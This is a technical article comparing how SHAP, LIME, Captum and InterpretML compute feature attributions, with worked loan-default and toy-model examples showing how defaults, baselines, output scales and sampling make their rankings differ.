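# Comparing explanations from SHAP, LIME, Captum and InterpretML on the same model

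## What the four libraries compute

SHAP, LIME, Captum and InterpretML are open-source Python libraries for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. Given a trained model and one input, such as a loan applicant's record, each can assign a number to every feature of the input. Users read the largest numbers as the main reasons for the prediction. The libraries calculate these numbers differently, so two of them can give different main reasons for the same prediction.

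In a hypothetical case, a bank's model gives an applicant a 0.62 probability of defaulting on a loan. SHAP ranks the applicant's high debt as the top factor and short credit history second. LIME, run on the same model and applicant, ranks the short history first. The two libraries can disagree like this even if neither has a bug.

Each list is an *attribution*, with one number per input feature giving that feature's share in or effect on one prediction. An attribution is a form of *local explanation*, which explains one prediction rather than the model's overall behaviour. The number being explained is the *explained output*. For the loan, it could be the probability, 0.62, or the log-odds, ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.49. Practice varies, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, uses the raw score that a classifier produces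 before any conversion to a probability.

Comparisons of two attributions often look only at the *top-k features*, the k features with the largest absolute attributions. *Agreement* is how closely two explanations of the same prediction match in top features, order or sign. Two explanations can agree and still both misdescribe the model. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does for a given input. *Stability* is how little an explanation changes when someone recomputes it or slightly changes the input.

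All of these results describe the model, so a large attribution for debt does not mean that paying off the debt would lower the applicant's real risk of default. Sarpong and Commey separate attribution from causal analysis because attributions support causal conclusions only under assumptions about how the data arose, and users rarely state these assumptions.

### SHAP and the Shapley value

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from cooperative game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In SHAP, the features are the members and the model output being explained is the winnings.

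The rule needs to know what each partial team would have won, which for a model means its output when only some features are known. A *value function*, written *v*(*S*), supplies that number for every set *S* of known features. Most models cannot run with blanks in the input, so something has to fill the gaps. One common choice is *background data*, a set of rows that supplies replacement values for the features treated as absent. With *m* background rows *b*, the calculation is

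$$v(S)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f\left(x_S,\; b^{(k)}_{\bar S}\right)$$

Here *f* is the model and *x* is the applicant. The calculation keeps the applicant's values for the features in *S*, fills in the rest from each background row, runs the model on every mixture and averages the outputs. A single reference input used as the background is called a *baseline*. A different value function averages the model's output over people who resemble the applicant on the features in *S*. Sarpong and Commey note that the two averages are equal only when the features are independent.

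The Shapley value of feature *i*, for a model with *d* features in the set *N*, is then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\left(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right)$$

The factorials come from averaging over every order in which the features can be revealed one at a time. The Shapley value of feature *i* is the average change in the output when *i* is revealed.

Suppose the bank's model used only two features, debt and credit history. The average output is 0.20 with nothing known about the applicant, 0.30 with only the debt known, and 0.25 with only the history known. Knowing both gives the full prediction of 0.62. Debt adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.37 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.235. History adds 0.05 or 0.32, which averages to 0.185. Of the total rise of 0.42, 0.27 appears only when both features are known, and the Shapley values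 split that part equally between them.

The two values add up to 0.42, which is the prediction of 0.62 minus the reference prediction of 0.20. Attributions that always add up to this difference satisfy *completeness*. SHAP therefore divides the difference among the features, and its size depends on the background data as well as on the applicant.

An exact calculation has to consider every subset of features, which means over a million subsets for 20 features. SHAP therefore contains several explainers that exploit what they can find out about the model. The project's page on PyPI, the public index from which most Python users install packages, describes five of them:

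- TreeExplainer reads the structure of a tree ensemble (a model that combines many decision trees, such as XGBoost or a random forest) and computes exact values quickly.
- LinearExplainer does the same for linear models, with an option to allow for correlated features.
- DeepExplainer works backwards through the layers of a neural network and gives approximate values. Its support for PyTorch, a widely used framework for building such networks, is only preliminary.
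- GradientExplainer also approximates, using the network's gradients, and is slower than DeepExplainer.
- KernelExplainer needs nothing but a function that returns predictions, which makes it the slowest and the most widely applicable.

"SHAP values" in a published comparison can thus mean exact numbers or estimates resting on quite different approximations.

### LIME's local fit

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) does not divide up a total. It builds a *surrogate model*, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, in the neighbourhood of a single input. For the loan applicant, LIME generates many artificial applicants, asks the bank's model for a prediction on each, gives more weight to those close to the real applicant, and fits a linear model to the results. In symbols, it looks for the weights *w* that minimise

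$$\sum_{k}\pi_x(z_k)\Big(f(z_k)-w_0-\sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j\, z'_{kj}\Big)^2+\Omega(w)$$

Each *z* is an artificial applicant, and *z′* is a simplified description of the same applicant. The function π weights each *z* by its closeness to *x*, and Ω penalizes complexity in the linear model. The fitted coefficients *w* are the attribution.

A coefficient's meaning depends on the simplified description, *z′*. If *z′* holds the raw numbers, a coefficient is a slope, the change in the surrogate's output when one feature rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. If LIME sorts each feature into ranges, the coefficient compares being in the applicant's range with being outside it. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) object to reading coefficients as slopes when features are correlated, because such features rarely change one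 at a time. They also point out that a linear surrogate loses any curvature in the original model.

LIME's formula does not guarantee completeness. The surrogate's prediction for the applicant may differ from 0.62, and the coefficients need not add up to the distance from any reference. This partly explains why the analyst's two lists differ. SHAP's values account for the gap in the model's output between this applicant and the background applicants, while LIME's coefficients describe how the output varies among artificial applicants near this one. A model can respond steeply to credit history near this applicant even though debt accounts for more of the gap.

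The two methods are closer relatives than this suggests. Kernel SHAP, the method inside KernelExplainer, is itself a weighted linear regression, and Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* present it as the LIME procedure with a particular choice of loss, weights and penalty. The weights make the difference. For a set of *s* known features out of *d*, Kernel SHAP uses

$$\pi(s)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}$$

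With ten features, a set with one or nine known features gets a weight of 0.1, while a set with five gets about 0.0014. An artificial applicant who shares one feature with the real applicant therefore counts as much as an applicant who shares all but one. LIME's closeness weights would make the first applicant nearly irrelevant. The formula also gives infinite weight to the empty set and the full set, which makes the regression satisfy completeness.

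### Captum and integrated gradients

Captum is a library for PyTorch models, and its best-known methods use gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the model's output changes as each input changes, and PyTorch can compute it for any network built from differentiable parts. The simplest attribution is the gradient at the input being explained, named "saliency" in Captum. It can mislead where the network's output has levelled off. If more debt no longer raises the predicted risk, the gradient for debt is zero, even if the existing debt raised the prediction a lot.

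Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues published in 2017, deals with this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline *x′* to the input *x*:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\left(x'+\alpha(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes from the baseline to the applicant, with all features changing together. The integral averages the gradient along this path, and the factor in front multiplies that average by the feature's total change. The results satisfy completeness, meaning they add up to the difference in the model's output between the applicant and the baseline. Captum approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, so its attributions may not add up to exactly this difference. It can return the gap as a measure of approximation error.

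Captum's PyPI project page, *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, has an example small enough to check by hand. The network has three inputs, one hidden layer of three units and two outputs, and the baseline is all zeros. For one input row, integrated gradients gives attributions of −0.5922, −1.5497 and −1.0067 for the first output, which add up to −3.1486. That output is 1 at the baseline, so for this row it must be 1 − 3.1486 = −2.1486, and working through the weights confirms it.

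Integrated gradients gives the second row in the example attributions of 0, −0.2219 and −5.1991. The weights show that the first feature does affect the output here, despite its zero. It acts through two hidden units whose effects cancel exactly along the straight line from the baseline to the input, which is the only path the method uses. The feature's Shapley value from the same baseline would be about −0.69, so the page's general advice to read a zero as no contribution doesn't hold in this case.

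Captum's documentation has 14 entries for attributing a prediction to input features. Some of these methods combine gradients with baselines, such as DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network layer by layer. Others only require running the model, without gradients. These include feature ablation, which replaces a feature with its baseline value and records the change in output, and Captum's own implementations of Shapley sampling, LIME and Kernel SHAP. Saying only that an explanation came from Captum therefore leaves out the most important fact about it, which is the method that produced it.

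### InterpretML and the explainable boosting machine

InterpretML's main contribution is a model and not an explainer. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a *glass-box model*, one whose own structure can be read as its explanation. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* gives its form as

$$g(E[y])=\beta_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i,j} f_{i,j}(x_i,x_j)$$

The left side of the equation applies a link function *g* to the expected outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, *g* turns a probability into log-odds. The right side contains a constant, one function for each feature, and functions for some pairs of features that the training procedure selects. Training uses boosting, which builds each function from many small corrections. It updates the function for one feature at a time, in rotation and with a very low learning rate, so that the order of the features does not matter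 and correlated features have similar chances to explain the outcome.

After training, each function works as a lookup table. To score an applicant, the EBM looks up the contributions for that applicant's debt, credit history and so on, adds them to the constant and converts the sum to a probability. The local explanation is the list of these contributions. It involves no sampling or approximation, so it is faithful to the EBM in the narrow sense that it shows the values the model added up.

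An EBM classifier's contributions are in log-odds, so they are not directly comparable with another library's explanation of the probability. Each pair term belongs to two features, so anyone who wants one number per feature has to decide how to divide it. If an EBM has no pair terms, revealing a feature moves the score by the same amount whatever else is known, so the feature's Shapley value is its contribution minus the average contribution over the background data. SHAP's values must then match the EBM's contributions up to that constant, provided SHAP explains the log-odds and fills in absent features from background rows.

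### What each library needs and returns

| Library | Method | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | KernelExplainer | Prediction function and background data | Estimated Shapley values and a reference prediction |
| SHAP | TreeExplainer | Structure of a supported tree model | Exact Shapley values and a reference prediction |
| SHAP | DeepExplainer, GradientExplainer | Neural network with access to its layers or gradients, and background data | Approximate Shapley values |
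| LIME | Weighted local linear fit | Prediction function and, for tables, training data | Coefficients of a local surrogate |
| Captum | Integrated gradients | PyTorch model with gradients, and a baseline | One number per input element, with an optional error measure |
| Captum | Feature ablation, Shapley sampling, LIME, Kernel SHAP | A model that Captum can run forward; no gradients | One number per feature or group of features |
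| InterpretML | EBM | Training data; the EBM is the model | Contributions of single features and pairs, which add up to the score |
| InterpretML | ShapKernel, LimeTabular | Prediction function and data | Results from the SHAP and LIME packages |

A PyTorch neural network trained on tabular data is a natural choice of model for the comparison. Captum can compute its gradients directly, while SHAP's KernelExplainer and LIME can use a short wrapper function that accepts rows of data, runs the network and returns probabilities. A random forest is less suitable because its output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, which rules out integrated gradients.

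### What "the same model" can mean

In the strictest sense, two libraries explain the same model when they query one set of trained weights, with the same data preparation and the same explained output. This strict definition matters because explanations can differ between models trained on the same data. Salih and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on ten variables from 1,500 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, to separate people who had had a heart attack from people who had not. The four were about equally accurate, but SHAP's overall ranking placed body mass index last for two of them, seventh for another and third for the fourth. In LIME's explanations of a single participant, alcohol consumption pointed towards a heart attack under two classifiers and away from it under the other two. One participant is little evidence of how common such reversals are,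 but an analyst who ran SHAP on one of these classifiers and LIME on another could not tell how much of any difference came from the libraries.

Data preparation affects which features the attributions describe. In InterpretML's *Explain Blackbox Classifiers*, an example using census income data, the model is a pipeline that recombines the columns by principal component analysis and then applies a random forest. LIME and SHAP query the whole pipeline, so their attributions belong to the original columns. Captum attributes the output to whatever enters the PyTorch network. If a similar recombination took place outside the network, Captum's features would be mixtures of the original columns, and its attributions could not be compared feature by feature with those from LIME and SHAP. Ordinary rescaling of each column does not cause this problem for integrated gradients, as long as the baseline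 is rescaled the same way. Networks that use dropout, which switches off random units during training, also need to be in evaluation mode, since otherwise repeated queries with the same input return different outputs.

The EBM cannot directly explain another model, such as the network. If the bank trains an EBM on the same loan records, it gets a second model, which may make similar predictions but use the features differently. Training the EBM on the network's predictions instead of the true outcomes makes it a surrogate for the network across the whole dataset, whereas LIME's surrogate covers one neighbourhood. The EBM's contributions then describe the network only as well as the EBM reproduces the network's output. The bank would have to check that fit on held-out records, including some near the applicant in question, because a good average fit can hide a poor one where data is sparse.

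InterpretML's tools for explaining outside models are largely wrappers around the other libraries. InterpretML's *LimeTabular* page describes a class that exposes the tabular explainer "from lime package". The ShapKernel page describes the same arrangement for SHAP, with any extra settings passed to SHAP's KernelExplainer. The InterpretML repository credits both packages. *Supported Models*, from the sister project Interpret-Community, describes a similar design in which one explainer picks a SHAP method to suit the type of model.

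InterpretML's ShapKernel runs SHAP's own code, so any difference between their results probably comes from the background data, the random sampling or the package version. Captum's LIME and Kernel SHAP are separate implementations, so comparing them with the original packages tests whether different code for the same method gives the same result.

### Origins and current versions

LIME is the oldest of the four. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published the method in 2016. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP in 2017 as a way to unify several methods, including LIME. Most of the SHAP library's algorithms came out of Lee's laboratory at the University of Washington and Microsoft Research. Facebook released Captum, and version 0.1.0 has been on Anaconda since about October 2019. Samuel Jenkins, Harsha Nori, Paul Koch and Rich Caruana created InterpretML, which dates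 from the same year. Its EBM is a fast version of a method that Caruana published in 2013 with Yin Lou, Johannes Gehrke and Giles Hooker.

The four libraries have been updated at different rates. SHAP reached version 0.54.1 in October 2026, and Captum is at 0.9.0. piwheels' *interpret-core* page, which tracks InterpretML's core package, lists 0.7.8 from March 2026. LIME's current release on PyPI is still 0.2.0.1, which DepScope's *lime* entry dates to June 2020. A comparison from 2021 and one from 2026 therefore probably used the same LIME code but quite different versions of the other three. If a paper omits version numbers, readers can't check which code produced its explanations.

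## What the documentation and code show

SHAP and Captum each include a method named KernelSHAP, and Captum has its own version of LIME. With default settings, the two versions of either method are likely to give different numbers because they sample the model differently and fit different regressions to the results.

### KernelSHAP in SHAP and Captum

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a limited number of model runs. For one input with *d* features, the steps are:

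1. Draw a number of *coalitions*, which are sets of features that keep the input's own values.
2. For each coalition, fill in the remaining features from background data or a baseline.
3. Run the model on the completed rows. With several background rows, average the outputs for each coalition.
4. Give each coalition its Shapley weight, using Kernel SHAP's formula for π(*s*).
5. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the output from *d* yes-or-no variables, one for each feature's membership of the coalition. The coefficients are the attributions.

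The bank's two-feature model is small enough to work through. Its output was 0.20 with nothing known, 0.30 with only the debt known, 0.25 with only the history known and 0.62 with both. The infinite weights on the empty and full coalitions fix the intercept at 0.20 and force the two coefficients to add up to 0.42. If debt's coefficient is φ, history's is 0.42 − φ. The regression tries to bring φ close to 0.10, the rise from revealing debt alone, and 0.42 − φ close to 0.05, the rise from revealing history alone. It therefore minimises

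$$(\phi-0.10)^2+(\phi-0.37)^2$$

The minimum is at φ = 0.235, which matches debt's exact Shapley value.

SHAP's documentation gives KernelExplainer's default number of coalitions, "auto", as 2*d* + 2,048 for *d* features. With ten features that is 2,068, more than the 1,022 coalitions that exist besides the empty and full ones, so KernelExplainer can use them all. A notebook in the documentation confirms that it is exact for small numbers of features. The default number is enough to cover every coalition for up to 11 features. With 12 there are 4,094 coalitions, and KernelExplainer has to sample.

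Captum uses 25 coalitions by default. The parameter description on its *KernelShap* page gives 50, but the function signature on the same page sets 25, and the signature determines what runs. In Captum's code, two of the 25 are the full and empty coalitions, and the other 23 are random. The code gives the full and empty coalitions a weight of 1,000,000 in place of infinity.

Captum also applies the Shapley weights at a different point, when it samples coalitions. It first picks a coalition size *k* with probability proportional to 1/(*k*(*d* − *k*)), then picks a random coalition of that size. Every random coalition has a weight of 1 in the regression. Over many draws this is equivalent to Shapley weighting, but a sample of 23 draws can be far from the average.

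Suppose a single baseline gave the same four outputs for the bank's model. Captum would divide its 23 draws at random between "debt only" and "history only". If 15 were "debt only", the regression would give debt 0.194 and history 0.226, reversing their order. A reversal needs at least 14 "debt only" draws, which has a binomial probability of about 20%. SHAP would use each coalition once and return 0.235 for debt every time.

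Paired sampling, which follows every coalition with its complement, would remove the error in this example because "debt only" and "history only" would come up equally often. *Shapley Values* (2025), a theoretical paper on sampling methods, proves that paired KernelSHAP is exact whenever the model's interactions involve at most two features. ModelOriented has removed unpaired sampling from its R implementation of KernelSHAP. Captum's code draws each coalition independently.

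Captum's default of 25 samples is too few for a model with 25 or more features. The regression then has at least 26 unknowns, counting the intercept, and only 25 data points. Infinitely many sets of attributions fit those points perfectly, and the solver returns one of them without an error message.

The replacement values differ too. SHAP requires the user to supply background data, whereas Captum replaces every absent feature with zero unless the user supplies a baseline. Zero represents the average applicant if the bank has standardised its columns, but an applicant with no income and an age of zero if the columns are raw. Captum accepts one baseline per input, but a user can reproduce the effect of SHAP's background data by running Captum once for each background row and averaging the attributions. Apart from sampling error, this gives the same Shapley values, because averaging the attributions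 is equivalent to averaging the outputs first.

### SHAP's ten-feature limit

By default, KernelExplainer gives a nonzero attribution to at most ten features. It selects them with a lasso, a regression whose penalty sets weak coefficients to zero, and then estimates their attributions without the penalty. Completeness still holds, so the selected features receive the attribution that the others would have had. Captum's KernelSHAP uses plain linear regression and keeps every feature.

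This default, `l1_reg="num_features(10)"`, dates from version 0.47.0, released in March 2025. The earlier default selected features only when SHAP had evaluated less than 20% of the possible coalitions, which happened with 14 or more features under the default budget. For the same model and data with 12 features, version 0.46.0 could therefore return 12 nonzero attributions, while version 0.47.0 returns at most 10. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) do not list the change under 0.47.0, although the developers had announced it long before, in the notes for version 0.28.0.

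Not all packages built around the same method have made the same change. RAPIDS, a family of libraries for running data science on graphics processors, has its own KernelExplainer, which still defaults to "auto". Alibi, another explanation package, lists 0 or False in its documentation as the way to turn the selection off.

The later SHAP release notes, up to the release candidate for 0.53.0, list no further change to these defaults. Users of the current version, 0.54.1, can set `nsamples` and `l1_reg` themselves rather than rely on the defaults. Python's usual tool for inspecting a function's signature shows Captum's default values but not the defaults for these two arguments, because SHAP takes them as free-form keyword arguments.

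### LIME in the lime package and Captum

The two versions of LIME differ even more. By default, the tabular explainer in the lime package draws 5,000 artificial rows, and Captum draws 25. The lime package includes the row being explained among its samples. Captum switches each feature on or off with equal probability, so with ten features the original row has only about a 2% chance of being among the 25.

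LIME's and Captum's coefficients measure different things. According to LIME's documentation, the package sorts each continuous column into quartiles, so the coefficient for debt compares the applicant's quartile with the other three. Captum's code doesn't use bins, and its coefficient compares the applicant's exact debt with a baseline value, normally zero. For an applicant near the middle of the range, LIME's coefficient could be close to zero because the model predicts lower risk below that quartile and higher risk above it. Captum's could still be large because the applicant's debt is far above zero.

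LIME needs a rule for closeness, and the default rules are surprisingly loose. The lime package draws its artificial rows from the spread of the whole training set, not from around the applicant, and leaves it to a kernel to favour the nearby ones. The kernel's default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. With ten binned columns the width is about 2.37. An artificial row that falls outside the applicant's quartile in all ten columns is √10 ≈ 3.16 away, and its weight is

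$$\exp\left(-\frac{10}{2\times 2.37^2}\right)\approx 0.41$$

A row that matches the applicant in every column has a weight of 1, and the most distant row possible has a weight of about 0.4, whatever the number of columns. A narrower kernel would make the distant rows nearly irrelevant, but the user has to set it. DIANNA's *lime_tabular*, a wrapper around the lime package, uses a wider kernel by default, with a width of 25. This gives the most distant row a weight of 0.99, so the explanation is effectively not local.

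Captum weights each altered input by its closeness to the original, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, with a kernel width of 1.0. When the baseline is zero, the weights run from 0.61 to 1. The angle depends on the raw size of the numbers. If one feature is much larger than the rest, such as an income in dollars, removing any other feature barely changes the angle, and the altered row counts as almost identical to the original.

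The regressions also treat small effects differently. The lime package uses ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients but seldom makes them exactly zero, and it reports at most ten features unless the user raises the limit. Captum uses a lasso with a penalty of 0.01. An on-off variable that is on half the time has a variance of 0.25, so the penalty shrinks each coefficient toward zero by roughly 0.01/0.25 = 0.04. A feature that changes the predicted probability by three percentage points therefore gets a coefficient of zero.

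An older copy of Captum's documentation gives the default penalty as 1.0, which puts the threshold at about 4. No feature can change a probability by more than 1, so every attribution for a probability comes out as zero. Log-odds have no upper limit, so some features could still have nonzero attributions. Results from an early version of Captum may therefore reflect the penalty more than the model.

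### Probabilities and log-odds

For classifiers, LIME's documentation specifies a function that returns probabilities. Captum explains whatever the network returns, which is often a raw score. SHAP also explains the function's output by default, but its `link="logit"` option converts the explanation of a probability to log-odds.

The choice can change the order of features as well as their size. Imagine a third feature in the bank's model, a recently missed payment. Revealing only debt gives a probability of 0.50, and revealing only history gives 0.40. Once the model also has the missed payment, debt gives 0.95 and history 0.99. For three features, the gap between the Shapley values of debt and history is the average of these two differences:

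$$\phi_{\text{debt}}-\phi_{\text{history}}=\frac{(0.50-0.40)+(0.95-0.99)}{2}=0.03$$

Debt ranks above history when the outputs are probabilities. In log-odds, the same four outputs are 0, −0.41, 2.94 and 4.60, and debt's attribution minus history's becomes −0.62, so history ranks above debt. The ranking changes because a step from 0.95 to 0.99 is small as a probability but large in log-odds.

Two analysts can get different attributions even when both choose log-odds. With SHAP's logit option, the code averages probabilities over the background data and then converts the average to log-odds. If the analyst instead supplies a function that returns log-odds, the code averages those. For two background applicants with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.38, the reference prediction is −1.39 with the logit option and −2.19 with the log-odds function, so the attributions add up to different totals. SHAP's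 developers fixed errors in KernelExplainer's logit option in version 0.47.0, so older log-odds results from that option are worth recomputing.

Selecting the class is another source of mistakes. The lime package explains class 1 by default, even if the model predicted a different class. In version 0.45.0, SHAP changed its return format from a list with one entry per class to a single array whose first dimension is the row. In an old script, `shap_values[1]` selected the attributions for class 1, but it now selects those for the second row of data. SHAP's PyPI page still has a KernelExplainer example with the old indexing. According to its comment, the example shows one flower's attributions for the species setosa, but under the new format the code selects the first feature's attributions for all three species.

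### Columns, variables and multiplication by the input

Many models receive a categorical variable as several *one-hot* columns, one for each category, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. If the applicant is self-employed and the background applicant is salaried, two columns differ. A method that treats the columns as separate features will query the model about applicants who are both self-employed and salaried, and about applicants who are neither. It also splits the attribution for employment between the two columns. If each column receives 0.06, both rank below a debt attribution of 0.10, although employment as a whole accounts for 0.12.

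Captum's `feature_mask` setting groups columns so that they switch together. The lime package takes each categorical variable as a single column of integers. For SHAP, the simplest solution is probably a wrapper function that accepts the variable as one column and one-hot encodes it just before calling the model. The same wrapper works for lime. Adding up the separate Shapley values afterwards does not generally give the same result, because the total still depends on the impossible applicants.

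Some gradient methods return a rate of change, while others multiply that rate by the feature's distance from the baseline, so their results are in different units. For example, a linear score might rise by 0.3 for each missed payment and by 2.0 for each unit of debt-to-income ratio. If an applicant has four more missed payments than the baseline and a ratio 0.2 higher, the debt ratio ranks first by rate, but missed payments rank first after multiplication, at 1.2 against 0.4. Only the multiplied numbers add up to the difference in score, so they are the ones to compare with SHAP values. Captum's DeepLIFT methods have a `multiply_by_inputs` option that switches between the two.

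### DeepLIFT/SHAP and the convergence check

DeepLIFT/SHAP averages DeepLIFT attributions computed against several baselines (references). SHAP and Captum calculate it differently. SHAP's DeepExplainer uses Shapley equations for operations such as maximums and products, while Captum's DeepLIFT supports only the *Rescale rule*, according to Captum's PyPI page.

The Rescale rule replaces a nonlinear layer's gradient with the change in the layer's output divided by the change in its input. If a layer squares its input, and the input rises from 0 at the baseline to 3, the output rises by 9. The gradient at 3 is 6, and multiplying it by the change in input gives 18, twice the true rise. The Rescale rule uses 9/3 = 3 instead, and 3 × 3 gives the correct 9. The code applies the rule to a list of nonlinear layer types. It treats any other layer as linear and uses the ordinary gradient.

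The *convergence delta* can reveal this kind of failure. It measures how far the attributions are from completeness. For multipliers *A*, an input *x* and a reference *x′*, it is

$$\delta=\sum_i A_i(x_i-x'_i)-\left(f(x)-f(x')\right)$$

In the squaring example, δ is 18 − 9 = 9 if the layer is missing from the list and 0 if it is present.

tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* applies the check to a real network. tangermeme is a Python toolkit for models trained on DNA sequences, and this page of its documentation compares its DeepLIFT/SHAP code with Captum's. The model, BPNet, predicts where a protein called GATA2 binds to a sequence of 2,114 DNA letters. One output is the overall amount of binding, and the other is its profile along 1,000 positions. The test input was a random sequence with a strong binding pattern, AGATAAG, in the middle. Both libraries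 used the same 20 references, made by shuffling the sequence.

For the overall amount, the two sets of attributions matched, and the convergence deltas were around 0.0000001. Explaining the profile required a custom layer to reduce 1,000 numbers to one. Neither library had this layer registered, and tangermeme's deltas rose to between 0.66 and 1.40. tangermeme printed a warning, but Captum returned matching attributions without one. After the developer registered the layer in both libraries, the deltas fell to almost zero and the attributions again matched. tangermeme has a setting for registering layers, but in Captum the developer had to edit an internal dictionary.

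The faulty attributions looked plausible because they highlighted the correct pattern in the DNA, though too strongly. The error was more serious for a weaker pattern, GATAA. The faulty attributions highlighted it too, but the highlighting disappeared once the layer was registered, and the model's predicted profile had no clear peak there. Without the check, a user could have reported a binding site that the model gave almost no weight.

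Captum's built-in figure failed in the opposite way, by giving a false alarm. Attributions for DNA models often need a correction because having one letter at a position rules out the other three. Captum lets users supply this correction as a custom function, but applies it before calculating the deltas, so the corrected values no longer have to add up to the change in output. For the overall amount of binding, Captum reported deltas between −2.3 and −3.8, although its attributions were identical to tangermeme's. Without the custom function, Captum's deltas for the same model were almost zero. The safe order is to run the check on the uncorrected attributions and apply the correction afterwards.

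Rounding also produces small deltas. In the same test, they reached nearly 0.0001 on a graphics processor and fell to about 10⁻¹⁶ with double-precision numbers. tangermeme's rule of thumb is that deltas regularly above 0.01 are a sign of an unregistered layer. That threshold comes from experience with DNA models, and a network with outputs in the thousands would need a different one. According to SHAP's *Releases* page, the PyTorch version of DeepExplainer has had a similar check, on by default, since version 0.43.0.

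A small delta does not prove that an explanation is good, because giving the entire difference to one arbitrary feature would also produce a delta of zero. The check is almost useless for KernelSHAP, since the regression forces the total to be right. In the bank example, the reversed attributions of 0.194 and 0.226 still add up to 0.42. Captum's LIME has no delta.

### Settings to align

Reading code can show that two calculations differ, and simple examples can show that the difference is enough to reverse a ranking. Measuring how much each setting matters for real models and data requires experiments that change one setting at a time.

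| Setting | Defaults | How to align them |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP coalitions | SHAP: 2*d* + 2,048; Captum: 25 | Set both explicitly, with thousands for Captum |
| Replacement values | SHAP: background data from the user; Captum: zeros | Use one shared baseline, or average Captum's results over SHAP's background rows |
| KernelSHAP feature selection | SHAP: ten features since 0.47.0; Captum: none | Turn off SHAP's selection with `l1_reg=0` |
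| LIME samples | lime: 5,000; Captum: 25 | Use 5,000 or more in both |
| LIME features | lime: quartile bins; Captum: on or off against a baseline | Recreate lime's sampling and bins with Captum's more general `LimeBase` class |
| LIME kernel | lime: Euclidean distance, width 0.75√*d*; Captum: cosine distance, width 1.0 | Supply the same distance and kernel to both |
| LIME regression | lime: ridge, at most ten features; Captum: lasso with penalty 0.01 | Give Captum a ridge model and raise lime's feature limit |
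| Explained output | lime: probability of class 1; SHAP and Captum: the output the user supplies | Explain one class on one scale; for log-odds, run lime in regression mode |
| Categorical variables | Separate one-hot columns unless the user groups them | Use Captum's `feature_mask`, and a wrapper function for SHAP and lime |
| Multiplication by the input | Varies by gradient method | Compare only multiplied attributions with SHAP values |
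| Custom nonlinear layers | Treated as linear by Captum's DeepLIFT | Register the layer and check the deltas before any correction |

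## Why correct calculations can give different answers

If an analyst aligns every setting and uses enough model runs to remove sampling error, each library returns exactly the quantity its method defines. The attributions can still differ because the methods define different quantities. This is clearest in models small enough to work through by hand.

### One product, three rankings

Take the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ and the input (2, 3), where the output is 6. From a baseline of (0, 0), neither feature can raise the output alone, since f(2, 0) and f(0, 3) are both zero. Each feature adds 0 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so the Shapley values are (3, 3). Integrated gradients follows the straight line (2α, 3α), where the gradient is 3α for $x_1$ and 2α for $x_2$:

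$$\mathrm{IG}_1=2\int_0^1 3\alpha\,d\alpha=3,\qquad \mathrm{IG}_2=3\int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha=3$$

If the baseline is instead (1, 1), the output there is 1. Revealing $x_1$ adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, and revealing $x_2$ adds 2 or 4, respectively. Shapley values and integrated gradients both give (2, 3). The plain gradient at the input is (3, 2), because raising $x_1$ by one unit adds 3 and raising $x_2$ by one adds 2.

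| Method | Baseline | Attribution | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, integrated gradients | (0, 0) | (3, 3) | Tie |
| Shapley values, integrated gradients | (1, 1) | (2, 3) | $x_2$ |
| Gradient | None | (3, 2) | $x_1$ |
| Feature ablation | (0, 0) | (6, 6) | Tie |

All of these numbers are exact. Measured from (1, 1), $x_2$ ranks first because it has moved two units and $x_1$ only one. The gradient doesn't compare the input with another one, and it is larger for $x_1$ because each extra unit of $x_1$ adds 3 to the output. Under ablation, removing either feature reduces the output to zero, so each gets the full 6 and the two add up to twice the output.

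A baseline can remove a feature from the explanation. If the bank compares its applicant with someone who has exactly the same debt, both Shapley values and integrated gradients assign debt an attribution of zero, however much the model relies on it. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the product model at (1, 1), where a zero baseline gives attributions of (1/2, 1/2) and a baseline of (1, 0) gives (0, 1).

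### Where Shapley values and integrated gradients part

The two methods agreed above because of the model's form. They agree for any sum of products in which no feature appears squared or to a higher power. For $f=x_1^2x_2$ at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, they don't. The output is zero unless both features are known, so the Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2). Along the line (α, α), the gradients are 2α² and α², and integrated gradients gives

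$$\mathrm{IG}_1=\int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha=\tfrac{2}{3},\qquad \mathrm{IG}_2=\int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha=\tfrac{1}{3}$$

With a single baseline, Shapley values depend only on the model's outputs at the corners of the box between the baseline and the input. For a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the models $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2x_2$ have the same outputs at all four corners, so they have the same Shapley values. Integrated gradients instead uses the model's gradients along the diagonal from the baseline to the input. For $x_1^9x_2$, it gives 0.9 to $x_1$ and 0.1 to $x_2$, while the Shapley values are both 0.5.

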